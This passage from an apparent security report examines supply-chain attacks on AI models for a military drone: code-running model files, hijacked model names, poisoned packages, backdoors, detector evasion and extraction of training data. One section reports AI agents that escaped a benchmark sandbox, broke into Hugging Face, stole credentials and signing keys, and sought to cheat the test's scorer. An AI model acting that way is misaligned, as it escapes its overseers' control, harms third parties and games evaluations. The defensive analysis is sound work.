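Even if a vision model's developer is trustworthy, an outsider can replace its files or copy its name, and knowing who owns the developer does not prevent this. If such an attack can reach a drone in the field, a boundary around the government's photographs, or around the drone and its cloud host, is too small. The three main routes are a model file that runs code, a bad model under a trusted name, and a compromised package or password in the training environment.

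### Model files that run code

To share a trained model, a developer has to save it as a file, and many developers use Pickle, a Python module, to do this. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, which the computer carries out when someone loads the file. Those instructions can include starting another program, so a malicious file can give an attacker the same access as the engineer who loads it.

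The security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models of this kind on Hugging Face and reported them on 20 January 2025. Each contained code that connected the user's machine to an attacker's server and let the attacker control the machine. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. ReversingLabs noticed them because its scanner looks for model files that can start programs or open network connections.

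Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, had not flagged either model. ReversingLabs thinks an unusual compression format was the likely reason. It also found that Picklescan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it could miss malicious code in a damaged file. Both models' files were damaged partway through, but a computer loading them follows each instruction as it reads it, so the malicious code at the start would run before the damage caused an error. Hugging Face has since changed Picklescan to catch threats in damaged files.

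A more basic limit is that Picklescan works from a list of forbidden functions. Researchers at Checkmarx, another security company, found functions missing from the list that could run code. A scanner can also raise false alarms, since some developers put code in their model files for legitimate reasons.

These two files show that the scanner could fail, but ReversingLabs gives no miss rate, and it sells a competing product. It thought the models looked like tests of a new method, and it names no victims. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* gives stronger evidence of criminal use. It describes PyTorch files on Hugging Face that downloaded remote-access malware when loaded. PyTorch is a widely used machine learning library that relies on Pickle.

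A better defence is to use a format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors, which is already common. The loading software just copies the weights into memory, so the file cannot run code unless that software has a flaw. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends such formats wherever possible and says they rarely have significant downsides.

A download in a numbers-only format can still be unsafe, because the weights may contain a backdoor and the scripts that come with them may be malicious. The Australian agency also warns that attackers can hide pieces of malware among the weights, for other code to reassemble later. Fine-tuning and compression can break up the hidden pieces, so the drone contractor, which already does both, would get some protection.

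Suppose one of the drone contractor's engineers loads a malicious Pickle file in the training environment. The program hidden in the file can read the aircraft photographs and any passwords within reach. It would probably not reach the drone, because the engineers send the drone only compressed weights and their own software. To affect inspections, the attacker would have to use this access to change the training code or the finished weights, or to steal the key that signs updates.

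Isolated loading would stop this. The engineers first open the file on a computer that has no photographs, passwords or network connection. They convert the weights to a numbers-only format, pass on only the converted file, and wipe the computer before loading another model. If the scanner has missed a malicious program, there are no photographs or passwords for it to steal and it has no way to contact the attacker. It could alter the weights during conversion, but the attacker supplied those weights and could have altered them beforehand.

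The engineers could also record what happens during loading. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests building a profile of the calls a model normally makes to its software framework, then looking for deviations. A vision model that tried to open a network connection while loading would stand out.

### Taking over a trusted name

On Hugging Face, a model's name consists of its author's account name and a title, and a program can download the model by that name alone. This is a weakness because names can pass to new owners, as shown in *Model Namespace Reuse* by Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

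If an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the old account name and upload a different model under the original model's name. Programs that still download the model by name will then receive the new one. Users may notice the deletion, because their downloads fail until someone uploads a replacement.

They are less likely to notice if the author transferred the model to another organisation first, as might happen after a merger. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so everything appears to work. But if the author later deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's model takes precedence over the redirect.

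Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two large cloud platforms, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both listed Hugging Face models whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each platform, the researchers registered an abandoned account name, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them, and deployed it. They got into the machine running the model both times. On Google's platform this was a container with limited access, while on Microsoft's it gave them an initial way into a customer's cloud environment. They removed the malicious code afterwards.

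Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now checks every day for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. They also found thousands of open-source projects that were vulnerable because they referred to models by names anyone could claim, but they do not report that an attacker had exploited any of them. The cloud demonstrations matter even for a contractor that never visits Hugging Face, because it may get the same models through its cloud provider's catalogue.

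Criminals have used the simpler method of choosing a name that looks right. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model among Hugging Face's top trending repositories (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers. Hugging Face removed the repository. A numbers-only format would not have helped, since the malware was outside the model file.

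The number of victims is unknown. HiddenLayer counted more than 200,000 downloads, but in the first version of its notice it called that figure "likely artificially inflated". TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* treats 244,000 downloads as infected computers. That count is almost certainly too high, because a user also had to run the script on a Windows machine.

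In the drone project, the danger is greatest if the training script downloads the base model again each time the engineers retrain. If the model's developer has merged with another company and deleted its old account, an attacker can register the account name and upload a vision model with the stencil backdoor. The next time the engineers retrain, the script downloads the attacker's model without any warning, and the backdoor can reach the drone if it survives fine-tuning and the tests don't detect it.

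Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning, or requesting one exact version of a model instead of whatever its name currently points to. Hugging Face gives each version an identifier that depends on its contents. The attacker's new repository would not contain the pinned version, so the download would fail and the engineers would know something had changed.

For sensitive systems, they also advise keeping a checked copy in an internal mirror, a private store that the contractor controls, so that the training script never has to contact Hugging Face. Engineers should also search their code for other references to models, including those in default settings and old comments.

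Pinning and mirroring both preserve whatever the contractor first downloaded. If that was a fake model, the mirror will keep supplying it. Someone therefore has to check that the first download came from the real developer, for example by following a link from the developer's website.

### Compromised packages and stolen passwords

The best-documented package attack of 2026 involved LiteLLM, a library that lets programs use many companies' language models through one interface. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, starting at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. The maintainers later checked the last 20 versions and found no sign of earlier tampering, and an outside firm reviewed their work.

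The maintainers believe the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner that they ran automatically on their own code. Integrity360, a security company, says the attackers then published the malicious versions with a stolen PyPI token, which programs use like a password.

Researchers at the company FutureSearch discovered the attack because a bug made the malware keep starting copies of itself until their system crashed. Integrity360 puts this discovery at 11:48, about half an hour after the packages were quarantined according to the maintainers' timeline, so at least one of the times may be wrong. Malware without the bug might have stayed hidden for longer.

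Corgea (2026), another security company, relays an August estimate that the two versions exposed roughly 434,000 automated build pipelines at more than 2,500 organisations in those forty minutes. A separate analysis counted 78,330 secrets, such as passwords and keys, across 2,186 organisations, but it covered the same group's wider campaign from 19 to 24 March. These are estimates of exposure, and they don't show that attackers used every secret or entered every organisation.

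Automation helps explain why such a short attack could spread so widely. A pipeline that installs the newest packages once a day, at a random time, has about a 3% chance of doing so during a 40-minute attack (40 of 1,440 minutes). If it installs them every hour, the chance is about 67% (40 of 60 minutes). A pipeline that uses only pinned versions will not install the new release. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was not affected because it used pinned versions.

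Engineers building an inspection drone have little use for a language-model library, but their training environment depends on many other packages that an attacker could compromise in the same way. A malicious image-processing package could change the training data unnoticed, as the Coalition for Secure AI warns, or alter the weights just before the engineers save them. If the drone's own program includes the package, the malicious code would reach the field directly.

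The contractor can prevent most of this by pinning each package to an exact version and checking its hash. An internal mirror can also hold back new releases for a few days. A one-day delay would have avoided the LiteLLM attack. But a delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so someone needs to be able to let those through quickly.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends giving programs as few permissions as possible and using credentials that expire quickly. A training job's credential could, for example, open only the folders the job needs and expire after an hour, so a thief could not use it the next day. Malware already running inside the job could still use it immediately, so the credential should not allow anyone to change finished models or sign updates.

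### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke deep into Hugging Face's systems. Agents are models that can use computers and carry out long tasks. OpenAI was testing these agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

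The test environment had no direct internet access, and its agents could install software packages only through an internal mirror running Artifactory. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the mirror and used them to get onto the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board on the mirror, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

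According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset on 10 July. The next day an agent uploaded a specially made dataset that caused Hugging Face's processing servers to reveal passwords, and agents later used a similar method to run commands on those servers. In under 13 hours they went from control of one server process to administrator-level control across several groups of machines.

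The table combines OpenAI's report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Hugging Face's later timeline. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the timeline.

| Part of Hugging Face | What the agents did | Evidence of lasting changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset servers | Ran commands on 41 server processes | Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines |
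| Private source code | Downloaded four repositories and proposed a change to one | Nobody merged or released the change |
| Customer datasets | Accessed five that seemed related to cybersecurity benchmarks | None reported |
| Public models | No access reported | Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering |
| Published packages and container images | No access reported | Hugging Face checked them and found them clean |

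On this evidence, the agents did not alter any stored model. This finding comes mainly from Hugging Face, which has an interest in reassuring its users but did examine a detailed record of about 17,600 actions. METR's investigators studied the agents' behaviour and did not check the companies' accounts of the damage. They relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand long transcripts, and acknowledged that their data left out a small fraction of the activity.

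The agents also had little reason to change a model, because they were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI and Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the benchmark's solutions. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The incident is therefore good evidence that an attacker can get deep into a major repository in a few days, but weak evidence about whether a hostile state could replace a popular model there unnoticed.

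A hostile attacker might not have needed to get so far. The 14 stolen credentials gave the agents write access to Hugging Face, so an attacker could perhaps have used them to upload altered models to those users' accounts. If the drone contractor had pinned its base model in June, a new upload in July would not have affected it. A contractor that always downloaded the latest version would have relied on Hugging Face, and on every account holder whose models it used, to keep attackers out that week.

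Both companies detected the activity, but OpenAI was slower to understand it. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring connected several warning signs and exposed the intrusion. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but responders decided they didn't need to stop the test. After agents took over the mirror and caused an outage, OpenAI took the mirror offline on 5 July and blocked the flaws it knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had found another way out by 9 July. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July.

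### When the mirror becomes the target

An internal mirror can itself be compromised, which complicates the advice to use one. On 9 July OpenAI's agents also tampered with the mirror's store of container images, which are packaged programs ready to run. They made the store save an image they controlled under the name of a trusted one. A machine that requested the trusted image could then have received and run the agents' version. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did.

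This was the same kind of substitution that Saraf and Balassiano showed on public sites, but it happened inside the company's own defences. OpenAI's mirror fetched outside files on request, and many jobs shared one credential for it. A safer mirror for the drone project would contain only files that engineers had already checked. Training jobs could read from it but not write to it, and they would request each file by its hash. If someone swapped a file, its hash would no longer match and the job would stop.

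Short-lived credentials can fail in a similar way if an attacker steals the key that creates them. On 19 July another group of agents found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in the mirror, and used it to give themselves new administrator access. Deleting the earlier intruders' accounts would not have prevented this. The contractor therefore has to replace its signing keys as well as its passwords after a break-in, and should keep the key for drone updates off the training machines.

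### How far the known attacks got

None of the published accounts of these attacks identifies a fielded defence system among the victims. The attackers and researchers reached developers' computers, build pipelines, cloud machines and a major repository. Nobody has publicly shown a corrupted model or package passing a contractor's tests and changing what a deployed military system does.

The lack of public reports is only weak reassurance. The Pentagon has no general duty to publish the incidents that contractors report, and a backdoor can look like an ordinary error. However, each remaining step gives the contractor another chance to stop the attack, and criminals who want passwords have no reason to continue the attack as far as the drone.

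Even so, the evidence rules out a boundary that starts at the finished drone. An attacker who controls the training environment can change the model before anyone signs it, and the LiteLLM case shows that malicious packages can enter such environments at many organisations at once. The Pentagon's guidance on authorising deployed systems may not cover a contractor's rented training machines, which is a serious gap in the third view.

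The rule about government information covers those machines because they hold the photographs, but it less reliably covers the controls that keep malicious files out. A mirror connected to the training environment would probably count as a security protection asset, so an assessor would examine its security function. But the isolated computer on which engineers first open public models could be out of scope, so an assessor might never ask whether the contractor has one.

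A contractor can pin versions, use a controlled mirror, load models in isolation and limit credentials on its own computers, where an assessor can check these measures. The evidence does not show that the Pentagon must also put Hugging Face or every volunteer developer inside the boundary. These measures do not help if someone corrupted the weights before the genuine developer published them.

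## Whether tampering can be found in the delivered model

When a model is corrupted before publication, the contractor has to find the corruption by examining the file. If inspection could do this reliably, the Air Force could scan each delivery and reject corrupted models. It would have little need to know who trained a model or on whose computers, and much of the argument about the security boundary would be over.

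### How a model learns a backdoor

During training, software shows the model an image, compares the model's answer with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It does this many thousands of times.

In the stencil example, suppose the training set has 50,000 correctly labelled photographs and the attacker adds 200 of corroded panels beside the stencil, all labelled "sound". A model that ignored the stencil would disagree with the labels on most of these 200, which training counts as errors. Training therefore pushes the model towards treating corrosion as damage unless the stencil is there. The 50,000 correctly labelled photographs keep the model accurate on everything else. The exception for the stencil exists only as small changes across many weights that the model also uses for other photographs, so an engineer can't find it by reading the file.

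*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early demonstration of backdoors, treated them as a supply chain problem because many users were already paying a cloud company to train their models or starting from a model someone else had trained. The researchers built networks that performed as well as the best available ones on the user's own training and validation images but failed on inputs the attacker chose. One network, which recognised US street signs, mistook a stop sign with a particular sticker for a speed limit sign. After they retrained it for another task, the sticker still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average.

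### What a clean test result shows

The BadNets networks passed their users' tests, and a little arithmetic shows why more testing would not have helped much. Let p be the chance that a model fails on an image drawn at random from the conditions it will meet in service. It passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

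p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

With no failures in 10,000 trials, p is at most about 0.03%, or three images in 10,000. This limit is useful for ordinary mistakes if the test images resemble the ones the drone will take.

Passing a test on 10,000 random images is almost no evidence that the model handles the stencil correctly. If one image in a million contains the trigger, the test has about a 1% chance of including one. If the attacker chose a mark that appears on no aircraft until an accomplice paints it there, the chance is zero, and testing another million images would not change that. The model could fail on every panel with the stencil and still have an overall failure rate far below 0.03%.

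Engineers could try to guess the trigger by pasting tape, emblems and stencils onto test photographs. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it tests only the marks they think of. Even a ten-by-ten grid of black and white squares has 2^100 possible patterns, or about 1.3 × 10^30.

### How few poisoned examples it takes

The 200 photographs in the example are invented, but a large experiment found a similar number for language models. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Larger models got more training text, as they would in practice.

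The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They then gave each model 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, and measured how unpredictable the output became.

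The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for the same model would have required about 155,000 such documents. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. When the researchers taught an 8-billion-weight Llama model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, that number mattered far more than whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean examples.

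Gibberish is harmless and easy to measure, so the main experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach a model to hide corrosion or write insecure code. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, bypassing any filter that might have removed them. None of the models was a vision model or had more than 13 billion weights. Even so, the result means a buyer cannot assume that a developer's huge dataset will dilute a small amount of poison.

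### What later training and compression do to a backdoor

The drone contractor fine-tunes and compresses the base model, and either step might destroy a backdoor. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German at a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether a backdoor planted early would survive the instruction and safety training that commercial models receive.

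Evidence from 2024 suggests that some backdoors survive safety training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites Anthropic's "sleeper agent" experiments, in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove hidden behaviour that Anthropic had planted after the model's original training. More targeted methods may do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites targeted latent adversarial training, which improved removal in the models tested and did so without knowledge of the trigger.

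Deliberate attempts to remove a backdoor can also damage the model. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a programme called TrojAI to find and remove backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a leaderboard from late 2024 for removing backdoors from language models. After treatment by the entry with the best combined score, the triggers still worked about 66% of the time on average. Another entry cut this to about 41%, but the models' score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

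*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a 2026 attack by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model activates a backdoor. A contractor could test such a model on the day of the download, find nothing wrong, and then activate the hidden behaviour by fine-tuning it.

Compression gives attackers a similar opportunity, because quantisation rounds many different weights to the same stored value. With steps of 0.1, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker can train a malicious model, note what each weight rounds to, and then retrain the full-precision model to behave well while keeping each weight within its rounding range. Engineers who test the full-precision model will see good behaviour, but compressing it will bring back the malicious version.

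The drone contractor has some protection from this because fine-tuning the base model before compressing it moves many weights out of the ranges the attacker chose. An intruder in the training environment could still prepare the weights after fine-tuning. Compression may also weaken an ordinary backdoor by accident. The contractor can't assume either outcome, so it should both scan and test the compressed file.

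### What detectors found in TrojAI

TrojAI is the largest public test of backdoor detectors. From 2020, NIST trained clean and backdoored models, kept some hidden on its own computers, and ran competing teams' detectors on those. The main approach was to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small change that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many different inputs. A clean model usually needs a large change, so finding a small one suggests a planted trigger. Other detectors calculated statistics from the weights and compared them with those of known clean and backdoored models.

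The programme scored detectors mainly by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the best published result from the teams that mainly used trigger reconstruction, alongside one team's results from weight statistics.

| Task and date of the round | Mainly trigger reconstruction (AUC) | Weight statistics (AUC) |
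|---|---|---|
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malware detection, February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | Not reported |

Object detection is closest to the drone's task, because the model has to locate things in a picture. ODSCAN, the leading backdoor scanner for these models, reconstructs patches like the sticker in BadNets. Older methods took about 50 hours to scan one model, and ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising parts of each image. An AUC of 0.93 still means that if one clean model is compared with one backdoored model, the clean one looks more suspicious about 7% of the time. A contractor also cannot work out from the AUC how many clean models it would have to reject to catch, say, 95% of the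 backdoored ones.

The perfect score on language models was fragile. Evaluators later tried the four top detectors on 12 backdoored models whose triggers worked less reliably, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. The sample was small, and in an earlier round on question answering, the same kind of change lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. But an attacker might well accept an unreliable trigger if a fleet of drones will pass it hundreds of times.

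Clean models were also hard to judge, because some had learned false shortcuts that looked like backdoors. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that associates cows with grass. If mechanics stencil only the panels they have just repaired, an untampered drone model might learn that a stencil means sound metal. The contractor would want to fix this fault anyway, but it could not tell from the detector's alarm whether there had been an attack.

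### Newer scanners for language models

TrojAI did not cover language models with more than about seven billion weights. In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner for open-weight language models, which it had tried on models with up to 14 billion weights. The scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. It prompts the model to produce text freely, collects fragments that might contain a trigger, and ranks them by how strongly they draw the model's attention and make its output more predictable.

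The search doesn't have to find the exact trigger. Part of a long trigger word may be enough to set off the backdoor, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that even different words could set it off.

AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88%) whose backdoor produced a fixed response, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It also reconstructed working triggers for most of the models backdoored to write insecure code. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since by the formula for perfect test scores the true rate could be as high as 21%. *TokenScanner* (2026), which covers add-ons for image-generating models, reports no false alarms on 120 clean add-ons for each type of attack, for which the same formula allows a true rate of up to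 about 2.5%.

How much a scan helps depends on how common backdoors are. As an invented example, suppose that one public model in 1,000 has a backdoor and that a scanner catches 88% of these but also flags 5% of clean models. Of 100,000 models, it would correctly flag 88 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. A repository that scans everything would struggle with so many false alarms, but a contractor choosing one base model could pick another if the first was flagged. A model that passed would have about a one in 7,900 chance of being backdoored. The example assumes that the attacker has not designed the backdoor to escape the scanner.

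Backdoored models may also rarely show signs of poisoning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 freely generated samples from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, and only one was related to it. That sample stood out when the researchers compared the model's internal activity with that of a matched reference model. They made the same kind of comparison for a version of Qwen, a Chinese company's open-weight model. Politically sensitive Chinese topics were the most unusual group, which the researchers took as a sign of deliberate censorship.

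Comparison works best when the buyer has a clean original. The drone contractor can compare its fine-tuned model with the base model and look for changes that the aircraft photographs don't explain, which might expose an intruder in its own training environment. The comparison will not reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, because both models contain it.

Other researchers look for the trigger's effect inside a single model. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity) that predicted, with an AUC above 0.99, when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers knew the triggers in advance. It also found that the internal features that reveal a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching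 them off may not make the model safe.

An inspection can also miss tampering by measuring the wrong features. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model that switches from English to French after a Latin phrase. Through most of the model, probes for language still classified the text as English, because the trigger's signal travelled separately from the features the probes measured.

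None of these language-model scanners would work unchanged on the drone's vision model. Microsoft had not tested its method on models that handle images, and Reese and colleagues found that adapting a detector from one kind of AI to another took significant work.

Backdoors are harder to find when the attacker knows how the scanner works. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models by reading only their weights. When the attacker trained the backdoor without changing the part of the model that the method scans, and also disguised that part, the method did so in none of 16 models. Using random noise as the disguise left the backdoor fully effective in all eight models where it was tried. The models were small, but attackers can practise against any published scanner.

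### What the undetectability theorem rules out

Khilar's attacker defeated one scanner. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already asked whether an attacker could defeat every scanner at once in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They proved two results for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

One result covers testers who can run the model but not look inside it. If one-way functions exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester of this kind can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography depends on their existence. A tester is efficient if its computing time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem.

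The attacker adds a component to the model that checks whether certain digits in the input form a valid digital signature of the rest. Anyone with the secret key can sign an input by changing it slightly, and the component then determines the model's answer. Without the key, a tester has practically no chance of producing a valid signature, however many inputs they try.

The other result holds even if the inspector can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, and it applies only to particular simple learning methods. In the main case, called random Fourier features, the network has one hidden layer whose weights come from a random number generator and stay fixed. An attacker who tampers only with the random numbers can plant a backdoor so that no efficient algorithm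 can tell the network from a clean one. A similar result holds for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

Together these results rule out a scanner that can certify any model from any supplier as clean. They do not show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that an attacker can hide one from full inspection in a modern deep network. The signature method works on deep networks, but the researchers did not try to hide the added component from someone reading the weights. Kaneko (2026) notes in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that in 2024 other researchers built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of transformers, the networks behind most language models.

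A signature would also be hard to use against the drone in flight, because it depends on exact pixel values that a camera is unlikely to reproduce from a painted mark. The attacker would probably have to alter the image files instead. Fine-tuning may not remove the component, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that signature backdoors can survive further training. Adding random noise to each image before the model processes it can block a backdoor that relies on small changes, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can plan for it, and too much noise would hide a faint crack.

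Kaneko's findings on ordinary data poisoning are more favourable to defenders. If the secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, a defender with the weights and enough examples of the trigger can reconstruct the rule. The same training procedure that taught the model the rule can teach it to the defender's model, with no more examples than the attacker used. In Kaneko's tests on four language models, attackers planted a simple secret rule with 86–94% accuracy and defenders recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule was designed to be hard to learn, both accuracies stayed close to 50%, the level of guessing.

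This does not help a contractor that has never seen the trigger, because it has no examples to learn from. It would help more after mechanics had found corroded panels that the drone had missed. The result also does not cover an attacker who can edit the weights or choose the random numbers used in training. An outsider who poisons public images usually can't do either, but a dishonest developer or an intruder on the training machines may be able to do both.

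Scanning the inspection drone's model is still worthwhile, because it costs little and may catch an attacker who did not prepare for it. But the official who reads a clean result also needs to know who trained the model and who could change its weights, because the attackers with the most control over training are also best placed to hide a backdoor from the scanner.

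## Whether weights, search indexes and logs carry protected information

Model weights might contain some of the government's own information, as well as an attacker's backdoor. This matters most for the first view of the boundary, on which protection follows CUI. That rule is easy to apply to a folder of photographs, but harder to apply to the weights, search indexes and logs that AI software creates from documents, because someone has to decide whether these are CUI too.

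Suppose the drone contractor adds an assistant that answers mechanics' maintenance questions, such as why a certain panel keeps corroding. The engineers fine-tune a public language model on the Air Force's old repair reports, which are CUI, and load the same reports into a search index. When a mechanic asks a question, the software finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the prompt (the text the model receives), and the model answers from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. One repair report may now exist as the original file, traces in the weights, entries in the index and passages in the log of every prompt that used it.

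### What the weights retain

During training, a language model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. It mostly learns general patterns, but it may also learn a particular passage well enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. These are averages for particular models and methods, so a contractor can't use them to tell which of its own documents are at risk.

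To recover memorised text, an attacker gives the model the beginning of a passage and lets it continue. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains that researchers usually test this by supplying the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and checking whether the model produces the other 50 exactly. The chance of success is the product of the chances of getting each token right. If each correct token has a 90% chance, the model produces all 50 with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. At 99% per token, the figure is about 61%. An attacker can also try repeatedly. With a 0.5% chance per attempt, 500 attempts would succeed at least once about 92% of the time.

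Fine-tuning on a small set of documents can cause the same problem. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) inserted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each between one and 50 times, into the fine-tuning data of four small language models. They then gave the models the text that came just before each address or number and asked for the rest.

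The models leaked far more of the secrets that were repeated often in their training data. LLaMA-3.2-1B leaked 16.4% of the secrets that appeared five times, 64.4% of those that appeared ten times and 94.7% of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma-3-1B leaked almost none at ten repetitions but 61.7% at 50. In a separate check, the researchers repeated the same 50 secrets at different rates in the training data of a third model, Gemma-2-2B. It leaked none of them after one appearance and 90% after ten.

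The same part number or base may appear in hundreds of repair reports. The reports also follow set forms, which would help an attacker guess the words that come before a secret. However, the models in this experiment had one or two billion weights, and their training included a task that rewarded copying out personal details. A maintenance assistant might leak less, or more if it is a larger model.

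The engineers could use differentially private training, which limits how far any one example can change the weights and adds random noise to each update. In 9,600 tests, Noor and colleagues recovered none of the secrets from models trained this way. But the training made the models less accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another. LLaMA's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 47.4%, where guessing would score about 33%, and Gemma-2-2B's fell from 86.5% to 73.8%. The formal guarantee applies to one training example at a time, so it is much weaker for a part number that appears in 50 reports.

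A model can produce a sentence from its training data without having memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) illustrates this with a chatbot that repeats any text on request, whether or not the text was in its training data. A model could also easily guess a stock phrase such as "remove the panel and inspect for corrosion". A fair test therefore needs similar passages kept out of training, to show how often the model produces such text without having seen it.

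The drone's damage detector differs because it produces labels and locations instead of text or pictures. An attacker would have to reconstruct training images from the weights, typically by adjusting an invented image until it fits what the weights imply about the training examples. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) cites several attacks of this kind, but also evidence that the result depends heavily on the starting image and may be a plausible picture that was never in the training set. An attacker who reconstructed a photograph of a cracked wing therefore could not be sure that the aircraft existed. The attacker could still run the stolen model on other pictures to learn which kinds of damage it misses.

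### How text comes back out of a search index

The assistant's index contains embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for the meaning of a text. A separate model, called an embedder, turns each passage into a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers, and gives similar lists to passages with similar meanings. It does the same with the mechanic's question. The software then compares the question's list, q, with each passage's list, d, usually by their cosine similarity:

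(q · d) / (|q| |d|).

The result is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. The index returns the passages with the highest scores.

A contractor that deletes the repair reports but keeps their embeddings may still hold CUI. People can't read embeddings directly, but an inversion attack can recover text from them. The attacker trains one model to produce a draft of the text from its embedding and another to correct the draft. The embedder converts the draft into a new embedding, and the correcting model compares this with the stolen one and revises the text. These steps repeat until the match stops improving.

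In the best-known result, Morris and colleagues (2023) recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from embeddings in their strongest setting. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the method to newer commercial embedders, using texts of 60 to 80 characters and up to five corrections. They tested 800 texts in each category and ignored differences in capitalisation.

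| Embedder | General instructions recovered exactly | Health-related instructions recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, an older open model | 11.1% | 14.8% |
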